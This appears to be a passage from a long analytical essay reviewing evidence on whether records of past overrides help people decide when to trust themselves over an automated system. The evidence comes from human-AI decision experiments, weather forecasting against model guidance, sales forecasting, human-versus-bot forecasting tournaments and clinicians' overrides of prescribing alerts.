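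In a third experiment by Fügener and colleagues, about half of the 289 participants saw their own answer, the classifier's answer and the right answer after every photograph. They got 54.4% right and handed over 12.4% of the photographs to the classifier, compared with 53.4% and 12.0% for people without feedback. Feedback did not make their certainty a better guide to which photographs were hard. After a hundred rounds, they had not learned to rely more on either themselves or the classifier, even though handing over every photograph would have raised their accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

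This result deserves little weight. Participants were about 20 points less accurate than earlier participants on the same task, which the researchers link to poorer work on the recruitment platform during the pandemic. At least one person in each group got only 7% right, when random guessing would give about 10%. Half the participants handed over no more than one photograph in 100. Many may have clicked through without reading the feedback.

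### Overraters and underraters

*Knowing About Knowing* describes a more forceful attempt to correct people's self-assessment. Its 249 participants answered multiple-choice questions about the logic of short passages. For each question, they chose an answer, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. About half then took a four-question tutorial that gave the right answer to each question and explained it. If they had chosen a wrong answer, the tutorial also explained why it was wrong. The others answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone then answered six more questions and estimated their score again. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six and on two of the four tutorial questions.

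Before the tutorial, people who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people whose estimates were exact. This is the pattern that a correction ought to fix. Among the 87 tutored participants whose first estimates had been wrong, the average error did fall after the tutorial, from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But reliance improved in one group and got worse in the other:

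| | Underrated themselves at first | Overrated themselves at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| RSR (held firm when right) | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |
| RAIR (switched when wrong) | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Switched, all disagreements | 47% → 48% | 31% → 36% |

After correction for multiple tests, the first group's declines in accuracy, RSR and RAIR were significant, but the second group's improvements were not.

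The researchers suggest that people who had underrated themselves learned they were better than they had thought, saw the AI make mistakes, and came to feel superior to it. The table doesn't fit that explanation well. People who feel superior to an AI should switch to its answers less often and keep more of their own right answers, but this group switched just as often as before and kept far fewer.

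Luck could explain much of the change in both groups. Suppose everyone has the same ability, averages 57% correct (close to the real figure), and always estimates that they got four out of six questions right. People who get five or six right will count as having underrated themselves, and will average 86%. People who get three or fewer right will count as having overrated themselves, and will average 41%. On the next six questions both groups will average 57%, so the first will seem to have got worse and the second to have improved. Without anyone learning anything, the average error of the two groups' estimates will also fall, from 1.45 questions to 1.03.

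To separate learning from luck, the researchers would have to sort the untutored participants in the same way and see whether they changed too. *Knowing About Knowing* doesn't report that comparison. It does compare everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not, which is a fair test because the researchers assigned people at random. On the last six questions, the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy, RSR or RAIR. The researchers think this is because the tutorial helped one group and harmed the other, but both effects may have been small.

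RSR is also a very rough measure in this experiment. The AI gave wrong advice only twice in each set, so each person had at most two chances to stick with a right answer.

### Confidence in single cases

Someone who knows they got four out of six answers right still doesn't know which four. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to correct people's confidence in each answer. They reasoned that when a person and an AI disagree, the person should usually go with whichever states higher confidence, if both are well calibrated.

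To see why calibration matters here, suppose that there are two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. If the person's answer has a probability $c$ of being right and the AI's has a probability $a$, then when they disagree the person is right with probability

$$\frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a)+a(1-c)}$$

A person who is 90% sure of an answer should keep it when an AI is 80% sure of a different one, because the formula gives the person a 69% chance of being right. But if this person's "90%" answers are right only 65% of the time, that chance drops to 32% and the person should switch. The same correction would help an underconfident person keep their answer.

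In all three of Ma and colleagues' studies, participants used eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first study, 94 people each made 20 predictions with an AI's advice and no training. Those whose confidence matched their accuracy less well made more errors in their final predictions, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People who are worse at the task could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that poor calibration caused the errors.

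The second study compared three ways of correcting confidence in 241 people, who made predictions without AI. One group had to think of reasons each prediction might be wrong before rating their confidence. A second group could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, with 200 coins worth a dollar. The third worked through 20 extra practice cases. After each one, they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither, and at the end they saw a graph of their accuracy at different confidence levels. A control group just made predictions.

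Arguing against oneself and receiving feedback both improved calibration compared with the control group, but betting did not. People could lose at most five cents on a bet, so they may not have taken betting seriously. Arguing against oneself was more mentally demanding than the other methods. The control group was less well calibrated than the two groups that improved, but rated its own confidence as more appropriate, so the people who needed correcting did not realize they needed it.

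All three methods also made people more accurate at predicting incomes. Ma and colleagues believe the methods made people think harder. The feedback group could also learn the task itself from 20 extra cases with answers. This matters for the third study, which used the same feedback.

### Better first answers

In the third study, 57 people received the feedback and 60 did not. Everyone then judged 20 new cases. For each one, they made a prediction, stated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and made a final decision. The AI was right on 15 of the 20.

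People who had received feedback were better calibrated and ended with more right answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. They also had lower under-reliance, which Ma and colleagues defined as the share of cases with right advice in which the person's final answer was wrong. Their over-reliance, the same share for cases with wrong advice, was not lower.

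Under-reliance by this definition can fall without any change in how people respond to advice. Suppose someone's first answer is wrong in 6 of the 15 cases where the AI is right, and they switch to the AI's answer in 3 of those 6. Their final answer is wrong in 3 of the 15 cases, so under-reliance is 20%. After some practice, their first answer is wrong in only 4 of the 15, and they switch in 2 of those 4. Under-reliance has dropped to 13%, but RAIR is 50% both times.

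Something like this probably happened. With feedback, people's first answers were right 78% of the time, better than the AI's 75% and significantly better than the other group's first answers. Seeing the advice then made no significant difference to their accuracy. When people disagreed with the AI, feedback did not significantly change how often they switched or how often their final answer was right. Ma and colleagues did not report RSR, and their published figures are not enough to calculate it. But if people had learned when to keep their own answer and when to switch, their final accuracy on those disagreements should have improved.

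The habit of following the more confident side sometimes led to more errors. In 13 of the 20 cases, the AI's confidence was a good guide because it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and people who had received feedback made fewer errors than the others. In the remaining seven, where the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, they made more. Ma and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated AI will be a good guide more often than not, so the habit should help overall. But it is a rule for using the AI's confidence, and someone could follow it without knowing which kinds of people's incomes they themselves predict well.

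### Aligning with the AI

*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) repeated the income task and the feedback with new participants. In the first study, 128 people each made 20 predictions without an AI. After each prediction, they learned whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been appropriate. Cau and Spano counted people as well calibrated if their average confidence was within five percentage points of their accuracy. By this standard, 90.6% were overconfident, 8.6% were well calibrated and one person (0.8%) was underconfident.

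Twenty cases are too few to label individuals reliably. Someone who is right 60% of the time, and says so, has only about a 50% chance of scoring within five points of 60% on 20 cases. About a quarter of such people would be labeled overconfident and another quarter underconfident. But chance would produce both errors about equally often, so it can't explain why 116 people were labeled overconfident and only one underconfident. Most of these people really were overconfident, so correcting their confidence would mainly lead them to override less. The group included almost no underconfident reviewers, whom feedback might encourage to hold firm.

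In the second study, 159 people received the same feedback, followed by a summary of their results with a graph and a label. They then judged 20 more cases, with 53 people in each of three groups:

| Later help | Accuracy during feedback | Accuracy afterwards | Overconfident during feedback | Overconfident afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62.3% | 60.4% | 42 of 53 | 44 of 53 |
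| AI advice after a first answer | 62.9% | 70.3% | 49 of 53 | 25 of 53 |
| Personalized AI advice | 60.7% | 67.1% | 49 of 53 | 34 of 53 |

Without an AI, people were no more accurate after the feedback and no less overconfident. The comparison could miss some early learning, because people were already receiving feedback during the first 20 cases, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made almost all their progress in the first round. But even if people did learn early here, more than four-fifths of them were still overconfident.

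Ma and colleagues' participants did improve, but the two studies made different comparisons. Ma and colleagues compared people who had received feedback with people who had not, while Cau and Spano gave everyone feedback and compared earlier cases with later ones. Cau and Spano also chose equal numbers of people earning above and below $50,000, while Ma and colleagues tried to preserve the mix in the original data, in which most people earn less. Practice with that mix could teach participants to guess "less" more often, which would improve their scores without making them better at telling high earners from low ones.

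The personalized version chose a type of advice to suit each person's confidence and accuracy. Nearly everyone was overconfident, so 46 of the 53 people received the same treatment. They saw the AI's answer immediately when its confidence was high, and otherwise after making their own prediction. Personalizing the advice did not work significantly better than giving everyone advice after a first answer.

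People who received AI advice became more accurate and better calibrated, but Cau and Spano attribute this to people adopting the AI's answers and stated confidence. In the group that answered before seeing the advice, calibration error fell from 0.16 to 0.09 once they saw it. The more a person agreed with the AI, the better calibrated they ended up. This reflects the AI's calibration, which the researchers had ensured when they chose the cases.

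Cau and Spano's figures for the 49 overconfident people in this group allow a rough estimate of RSR and RAIR. These people ended up wrong in 11% of the cases where the AI was right and 86% of the cases where it was wrong. They switched in 59% of disagreements and were right in the end in 61% of them. If nobody abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed, the average person's 20 cases looked like this:

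| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 15 | 5 |
| First answer differed from the AI's | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Held firm | 1.6 | 0.7 |

That gives an RAIR of about 63% and an RSR of about 55%. It also implies that 59% of first answers were right, close to the 60.4% for people without an AI, which suggests that the estimate is not far off. When the AI disagreed, people therefore gave up about 63% of their wrong answers and 45% of their right ones. They may have done this just by looking at the AI's confidence, which was low in four of the five cases where it was wrong.

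The remaining overrides were right only about 30% of the time, and these people's accuracy would have risen from 70% to 75% if they had always followed the AI. The study can't show whether the feedback made them defer more or less, because everyone received it and nobody saw AI advice before it.

A personality measure in the same study showed how agreeing with the AI can affect both kinds of error. The measure, a test of open-minded thinking, asks how willing people are to consider evidence against their own beliefs. When the AI was right, high scorers ended up wrong in 11% of cases and low scorers in 20%. When the AI was wrong, high scorers ended up wrong in 86% of cases and low scorers in 74%, though this difference was not quite significant. High scorers were more accurate overall and felt more autonomous.

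### Small tests of a hard skill

The income task gave people little chance to improve on the AI by trusting themselves. In Cau and Spano's version, the AI used the same eight facts that participants saw, so nobody had relevant information that it lacked. On the estimates above, people's first answers were right in only 1.3 of the five cases the AI got wrong. Someone who always knew whether to trust themselves or the AI would therefore have reached about 81% accuracy, six points higher than by following the AI every time. The photographs in Fügener and colleagues' experiments left more room for improvement, as the best possible combination of human and classifier answers was 13 points more accurate than the classifier alone.

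It is also hard to detect a change in RSR with twenty cases and five AI errors. Cau and Spano's participants were right before receiving wrong advice only about 1.3 times each. If feedback raised RSR from 55% to 65%, a study would need roughly 370 such cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if every case were independent of the others. That is almost 300 people per group, and Ma and colleagues had groups of 57 and 60. Their failure to find a change in over-reliance is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

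The participants were online workers who spent between about 15 minutes and an hour on the task. Their careers didn't depend on it, they had no colleagues to answer to, and they had no reason to remember what they learned. The bonuses may also have affected their choices. Ma and colleagues paid one for getting more than 90% right, and Cau and Spano paid one for more than 85% in the main task. Following the AI every time would have scored 75%, so participants who wanted a bonus had to risk overriding it. Reviewers at a bank that paid them for every right decision would not have that incentive.

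These experiments all concentrated on people's confidence in themselves. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) instead tested information about the AI's reliability. In that study, 272 people predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000, and most received predictions from an AI that was right on 32 of the 40 cases. Alongside each prediction, one group saw how accurate the AI had been for similar people, and another saw the AI's confidence. Both kinds of information helped people tell when to trust the AI, and the accuracy figures seemed to help slightly more. Those figures came from sorting cases into recognizable types, which could also be done with an override record, but participants did not see their own accuracy for the same types.

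## Forecasters scored against a machine

People in those experiments had an hour or less to learn from their mistakes. Weather forecasters work with a machine's forecasts throughout their careers, and they usually find out the next day whether it rained. In the United States, the weather service has scored them against the machine for more than half a century. If a record of past overrides can teach people when to trust themselves, forecasters have had ample opportunity to learn.

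### Scoring a change to a forecast

A change to a forecast has a size as well as a direction, so "right or wrong" is too crude a score. The usual measure is how much error the change removed:

$$\text{value added} = \text{machine's error} - \text{error after the change}$$

Suppose a model predicts sales of 100 units, a planner raises the forecast to 130, and the company sells 120. The model's error is 20 units and the planner's is 10, so the change reduced the error by 10 units. If the planner had raised the forecast to 150, the direction would still have been right, but the error would have been 30 units, 10 more than the model's.

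For the chance of rain, the error is the squared gap used in the Brier score. Say the machine gives 20% on a certain kind of day when it actually rains 40% of the time. Here is what a forecaster gains or loses by raising the figure:

| Forecaster says | Value added if it rains | Value added if it stays dry | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | +0.28 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| 60% | +0.48 | −0.32 | 0 |
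| 70% | +0.55 | −0.45 | −0.05 |

An adjustment twice as large as the evidence supports gains nothing, and a larger one is worse than no adjustment. The table also shows why counting how often a change went in the right direction is misleading. These days stay dry 60% of the time, so raising the forecast chance of rain looks wrong on most of them, even though 40% is the best possible forecast.

### A winter of weekly rankings

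Since the early 1970s, American forecasters have worked with model output statistics (MOS), equations that turn the output of a physical model of the atmosphere into local predictions, such as the chance of rain in Boise. By the winter of 1974–75, forecasters in the National Weather Service's Western Region were barely improving on MOS. MacDonald (1977) reports in *The MAN/MOS Program* that the forecasters and MOS both had Brier scores about 25% better than climatology, a forecast that simply uses the historical frequency of rain. Some people argued that forecasters should stop changing MOS predictions for more than 12 hours ahead.

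The region's scientific staff recalculated that winter's scores as if no forecaster could differ from MOS by more than a set number of percentage points. With a limit of 50 points, for example, a forecast of 20% when MOS gave 80% would count as 30%. The best limits were about 30 points for the first 12 hours, 20 for the next 12 and 10 for the 12 after that. On average, forecasters had adjusted the MOS figure in the right direction but too far.

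From December 1975, each of nine forecast offices received a weekly ranking of the offices by how much they improved on MOS. The staff also mailed each office a list of its own forecasts and errors beside those of MOS. They taught forecasters where MOS was weak and advised them to start with the MOS figure and depart from it significantly only for very good reasons. The table shows how much better the forecasters' Brier scores were than those of MOS.

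| | First 12 hours | Next 12 hours | Last 12 hours | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 1975 to March 1976 | 18.7% | 10.7% | 7.3% | 11.9% |
| March to October 1976 | 11.5% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 7.1% |

MOS stayed about 25% better than climatology that first winter, while the forecasters improved to nearly 34% better. They were still ahead in the second winter, by 8.4% at the end of January.

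Deference can't explain this gain, because offices were ranked by their improvement on MOS, and a forecaster who copied it would have scored zero. Some of the gain may have come from moving every forecast closer to MOS, which takes no insight into particular cases. But MacDonald reports that the limits of 30, 20 and 10 points soon looked too strict because some situations justified drastic departures, and that the results supported those departures. That suggests forecasters were also choosing their departures better.

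It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the scores, because the offices got rankings, lists of errors, new advice and training all at once, and there was no comparison group. The weather service had also been comparing forecasters with guidance since at least 1969, and the forecasters' lead had still shrunk to almost nothing by 1975, so keeping scores apparently wasn't enough. The improvement came when offices saw their own results every week, in competition with others, along with advice about what to do differently.

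Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, gives a reason why the lead had shrunk. A forecaster who departed from the guidance and was wrong usually faced criticism, but one who departed and was right seldom got any praise. Following the guidance was therefore the safe choice. Snellman, who ran the region's scientific division, called the result "meteorological cancer": a forecaster could come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home. (Snellman was campaigning to keep people in forecasting and used the program's results to make the case.)

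San Francisco's office did best that first winter, improving on MOS by 22.6%. Snellman credits part of its success to the animated satellite pictures its forecasters always had available. The MOS equations could not use such pictures, so this is a small example of Meehl's broken-leg case.

Snellman also thought the official scores left out some of what forecasters did well. For airports, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the times clouds came below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for MOS, but the two sets of forecasts scored about the same under the service's standard procedure. Forecasters shown an override record scored that way would have learned to give up changes that pilots needed.

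Murphy and Winkler (1977) found in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities. Good calibration alone would not have been enough for them to know when to trust themselves over a machine, because the machine may be just as well calibrated and better at telling wet days from dry ones.

### A lead that depends on the machine

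By the 1980s, the weather service was keeping something close to a national record of overrides. *AFOS-Era Verification of Guidance and Local Aviation/Public Weather Forecasts* (Carter, Dagostaro and colleagues, 1985) reports that forecasters at 93 stations changed the machine's estimate of the chance of rain about 56% of the time between April and September 1985. Depending on the forecast, 47% to 55% of the changes went in the right direction. The changes improved the Brier score by 3.6% for the first of three 12-hour periods, by 1.4% for the second and hardly at all for the third.

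Part of the forecasters' early lead came from using observations made as late as two hours before the first period began, while the machine's were at least nine hours old. Carter and colleagues counted the changes because they thought forecasters should feel free to depart from guidance they had reason to doubt. But nothing in the results suggests that the counting made forecasters better at departing from it. The skill of both the forecasters and the guidance had stayed about the same since 1978.

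How good a forecaster's record looks also depends on which machine it is compared with. In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright compared official forecasts for 30 American cities from July to November 2003 with four versions of MOS, each based on a different model. They also tested the plain average of the four.

| | Average temperature error | Brier score for rain |
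| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasters | 2.35°F | 0.094 |
| Four versions of MOS | 2.56 to 2.68°F | 0.093 to 0.101 |
| Average of the four | 2.29°F | 0.090 |

The forecasters predicted temperature more accurately than any of the four versions of MOS, but less accurately than a simple average of the four. The exception was the first day's high, where the forecasters' error was 2.04°F and the average's was 2.10°F. A forecaster scored against any single version would have had a good record and a reason to keep making changes, but the same forecasts would have looked like wasted effort when scored against the average.

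In a longer comparison, Mass and Baars (2005), in *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, again found that the average matched or beat people at nearly all locations. People did best on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal for the season. (In the shorter study, they did worse than the average on days when the temperature had jumped by 10°F or more since the day before, so "unusual weather" is not a single type of case.)

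In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) followed the weather service's national forecasters for much longer. One of their measures was the threat score for an inch or more of rain in a day. This is the area where such rain was correctly forecast, divided by the total area where it fell or was forecast. For about two decades, the forecasters' next-day threat scores were 20% to 40% better than those of the two main American models.

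Those models kept improving. The main global model's threat score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. Novak and colleagues calculated that, at that pace, the model would need about 13 years to reach the forecasters' 2012 level. A similar calculation for 2001 had given 14 years, so the forecasters' lead had stayed almost the same for a decade, presumably because they started from the models' output and improved with it.

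But in 2012 the forecasters' scores for heavy rain were statistically indistinguishable from those of the best automated product, which combined many models and corrected their systematic errors. For high temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected set of European forecasts did significantly better than the forecasters.

Novak and colleagues also have some of the best evidence that forecasters knew when to step in. Forecasters often changed MOS temperatures by only a degree or so, which reduced the error by about 5%. Their rare changes of 8°F or more were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. This pattern would fit forecasters saving large changes for cases in which they had a strong reason. However, the comparison was with MOS, and large MOS errors are easier to spot for someone who can also see better guidance.

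Between 2008 and 2012, the forecasters nearly doubled their advantage over the leading European model in predicting heavy rain. Novak and colleagues think the forecasters may have learned when to depart from the model. They credit a policy of starting from the best available guidance and changing it only when confidence was high, much the same advice the Western Region gave in 1975. They expected more frequent scoring against the best guidance to help further, but the center had only recently begun this, so it can't account for most of the gain.

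### Editing the blend

American forecasters now start from a combined product of this kind. The National Weather Service's *National Blend of Models* calls the blend a "highly accurate, skillful and consistent starting point" for the official forecast. In a webinar, the National Weather Service (2026) explained that software corrects each model using its recent errors, then gives more weight to the models that have lately done best, though experts set the weights for a few quantities, including the chance of rain. The latest version was due on April 30, 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Upgrade of National Blend of Models Guidance* (2026).

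The purpose is partly to have forecasters edit less. In *An Update on Recent Development with the National Blend of Models*, Levine, Rudack and colleagues (2024) say the blend should minimize the time people spend producing forecasts so that they can spend more time explaining hazards to the public and officials. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues ask whether editing an automated forecast is really "forecasting", and how much skill people have to add to justify their place in the process.

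The blend also makes some of the corrections that forecasters used to learn from their scores. A forecaster who noticed that a model was always too cold in a mountain valley could once improve their score by warming its forecasts there. Now the software makes that correction from the same record of errors. Novak and colleagues point out that automatic correction works best on errors that repeat and less well in unusual weather, for which there are few past cases. That leaves forecasters to judge events such as a freak snowstorm or a late killing frost. People may well be the right ones to handle these events, but a forecaster's record will also contain very few of them, so it will take years to show whether the forecaster's changes helped.

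Forecasters who rarely override guidance may also get worse at it. Snellman compared them to athletes expected to perform in the big game without ever practicing. Novak and colleagues cite the meteorologist Lance Bosart, who worried that as automation spreads, forecasters may gradually lose the ability to recognize when to depart from guidance.

AI can now improve the guidance in large steps. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced a system that combines AI with a traditional physical model. The department expects its six-day forecasts to be as accurate as its five-day forecasts were, paNOW reported, a gain that previously took several years of research. It still describes its meteorologists' judgment as "critical" for interpreting the results. Those meteorologists learned when to doubt a forecast by working with the old system, so they will have to find out which of their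 habits still help.

### Planners and their sales forecasts

Companies that make or sell many products have a similar arrangement. Software predicts next month's sales of each product, and a demand planner adjusts the figure to allow for things like a promotion or a lost customer.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied such adjustments at four companies and found that they improved accuracy on average at three. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. A planner who moves a forecast by 40% probably knows about something specific, while one who moves it by 3% may only be tinkering. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went the wrong way, which Fildes and colleagues attributed to optimism. A planner can recognize both size and direction before knowing the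 outcome, so an override record could group cases by them.

The adjustments did less well at a large pharmaceutical company. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) compared the planners' adjusted forecasts with the model's for individual products in 35 countries. The planners' forecasts were at best as accurate as the model's and more often worse, because planners gave their own judgment too much weight.

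Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, describe a session at the company's headquarters around September 2007, where planners saw statistics on how they had adjusted the model's forecasts and how accurate the results had been. The planners also learned more about how the model worked. The researchers compared forecasts by 21 planners, each responsible for one country, before and after the session.

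| | 13 months before | 3 months after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left the model's forecast alone | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Raised it | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Lowered it | 42.6% | 44.8% |
| Average size of adjustment | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Planner more accurate than the model | 49.4% | 49.9% |
| Planner less accurate than the model | 50.2% | 48.3% |

The planners made smaller adjustments and fewer upward ones, both changes that the earlier research supported. Previously, their adjustments had made each forecast about 10 units worse on average. Afterwards, they made it about 70 units better. Legerstee and Franses conclude that accuracy improved substantially.

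That conclusion is too strong. The change in units just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.066, on a one-sided test), and big-selling products dominate it. As a share of each product's sales, the planners went from 1.8% worse than the model to 0.2% worse, which could easily be chance. They also didn't become clearly better at choosing which forecasts to adjust. They improved 49.6% of the forecasts they changed before the session and 50.8% of those they changed after it, a difference that is also well within chance.

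Fourteen of the 21 planners reduced the average size of their adjustments relative to the model's forecast, and those who reduced it most tended to gain most in accuracy. Among planners with similar reductions, accuracy improved more for those whose adjustments had become more varied. Legerstee and Franses take this as a sign that some planners had learned when to adjust the model's forecast and when to leave it alone. With only 21 planners, though, one or two extreme cases could produce the pattern, and at least one planner had been making wild adjustments that would probably have become less extreme anyway.

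The study had no control group, and it compared three months at the end of one year with more than a year before that. Nobody could check whether the effect lasted, because another company bought the firm in 2008 and many of the planners left. This is still the best available test of showing planners their record, and it found that they became more cautious, with at most a hint that they became more selective.

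Other companies could easily repeat the test, since they already have the model's forecast, the planner's and the actual sales, but many don't use these records. Legerstee and Franses cite two surveys in which 75% and 35.5% of forecasters said they used feedback on accuracy. They also cite evidence that people adjusted forecasts from outside sources more if they had received feedback on the accuracy of those forecasts. So feedback on a machine's errors may encourage overrides, as it seems to have done in the honor-roll experiment, while feedback on the planner's own errors discourages them.

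### When the machine catches up

Weather models took decades to catch up with forecasters. On questions about politics, economics and technology, AI did it in about a year.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Unlike the Weather Service's forecasters, the professionals don't edit the machine's forecasts, so these results compare two separate sets of judgments. The early figures come from Metaculus:

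| Tournament | Professionals' lead (points per question) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |

The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what happened. The professionals would lead by roughly 20 points if they gave a 73% chance to an event that happened and the bots gave it 60%.

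The gap between the professionals and the bots almost disappeared in the next year's spring tournament, which Metaculus ran with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points. That lead is like giving a 60.2% chance to an event that the bots put at 60%.

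In mid-2025, the professionals' record gave good reason to trust them over the bots. They had led in four tournaments in a row, their lead showed no sign of shrinking, and the chance of getting the latest result by luck was about one in 100,000. Within a year, that record was no longer a reason to override a bot. A significance test can't show that a machine will stay the same, even when it makes luck an unlikely explanation for past results.

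People keep citing such records after they are out of date. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute argued in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, based on a separate test, that AI had probably drawn level with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast*. It made some reasonable points, including that AI had not equaled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admitted the sample was small. It also cited the professionals' large leads in Metaculus's quarterly tournaments, although the tournament in which that lead nearly disappeared had already ended.

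A running average makes the problem worse. Suppose a forecaster beats the machine by 20 points per question for a year, then a new machine arrives and the lead falls to zero. The forecaster's average still shows a lead of 10 points one year after the change and 5 points three years after it. Giving recent results more weight would help. For example, if each quarter counted half as much as the one after it, the average would show a lead of only about 1 point after a year. But a record weighted like that never holds more information than three ordinary quarters. For a reviewer who makes 10 overrides a quarter, that is equivalent to at most 30 overrides, far too few to confirm a modest skill.

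The forecaster may also mistake the falling score for a decline in their own skill. The professionals could have been forecasting as well as ever in 2026 while the bots improved. MacDonald allowed for this in the 1970s by scoring forecasters against climatology as well as MOS, because MOS kept getting better and climatology did not. With both scores, a forecaster can tell whether their own skill has declined or the machine has improved. They might need more training if their skill has declined, or to override less often if the machine has improved.

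Rescoring the old judgments against the new model would be better still. A weather service can run a new model on data from past years, compare its forecasts with the ones people made at the time, and see which kinds of human changes would still have helped. This is harder with a language model, whose training data may include the outcome of last year's election. Its forecasts of past events would then look better than its forecasts of future ones, and rescoring would understate how much forecasters can add.

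## Feedback to clinicians about their overrides and diagnoses

Doctors often never learn whether they were right to override a computer, because the patient recovers anyway, goes to another hospital or doesn't come back. To judge whether an override was right, a hospital usually has to ask other clinicians, here called assessors, to read the patient's chart and give an opinion. Researchers have done this many times for prescribing alerts, which doctors are often right to override.

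### Alerts worth ignoring

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software checks the order against fixed rules and warns of problems such as a high dose or a known allergy. A doctor who places the order anyway overrides the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Doctors in these studies overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In most of the studies, assessors also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the studies that reported each type of alert separately.

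| Type of alert | Overrides that assessors judged appropriate |
| --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 84% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |
| Old age | 14% to 57% |

(The review's abstract gives different ranges for some types, such as 0% to 95% for interactions, but these don't match the studies it lists.)

Doctors could use a record of their overrides sorted by alert type, because they can see the type before they decide. Overrides of allergy alerts are nearly always right, often because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction, a reason close to Meehl's broken leg. Overrides of kidney alerts are much less reliable.

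Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, studied how doctors responded to relevant and irrelevant alerts. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse assessed 382 alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. These assessors judged only 28 alerts (7.3%) clinically appropriate for the patient, but they approved of the doctor's response to 353 (92.4%).

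| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Assessors couldn't tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant alerts (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alerts (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Park and colleagues found that the doctors overrode 355 alerts and were right in 340 of those cases (96%). A doctor who saw only that figure could reasonably decide to stop reading alerts. If ignoring an irrelevant alert is always right, a doctor who ignored every alert would have responded appropriately 354 times, once more than the real doctors did. But the 355 overrides included 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, and relevant alerts are the reason the hospital has the software. An override record for alerts therefore also needs to show the share of relevant alerts that the doctor heeded.

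Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, expecting them to be less relevant, and left out drug interactions, so the 7.3% is not an estimate for all alerts.

They also found that the hospital's log missed many overrides. The log counted 200 and the researchers counted 355, so it missed at least 155. The sample included 182 alerts that the log counted as not overridden, but in most of those cases the doctor had dropped the order and then entered the same one again within 48 hours. An override record built automatically from this log would have been badly wrong, even before anyone judged the cases.

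### Judging an override from the chart

Assessors usually first agree on criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and published data. They then read the chart for facts such as the patient's age, weight, laboratory results and earlier prescriptions, along with any reason the doctor gave for the override. If they disagree, they discuss the case until they reach agreement.

This method judges a decision by what the doctor could have known, so a good decision with an unlucky result still counts as good. This avoids one of the main problems with scoring decisions by their outcomes. But there may be no later fact, such as whether it rained or a loan was repaid, to check the assessors' judgments against.

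What researchers can measure is how often assessors agree with each other. Most use a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two assessors agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, kappa was excellent, ranging from 0.79 to 0.97. Park and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.47 on whether the alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

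Assessors can agree on most cases and still have a kappa of 0.28. Two assessors who each approve of 92% of responses will agree on about 85% by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.28 then corresponds to agreement on about 89%. (Park and colleagues had three assessors, so this is only a rough guide.) The assessors therefore probably disagreed about more responses, roughly 11%, than the 6% the group finally judged inappropriate. A doctor told by this group that one override was bad would have good grounds to dispute it.

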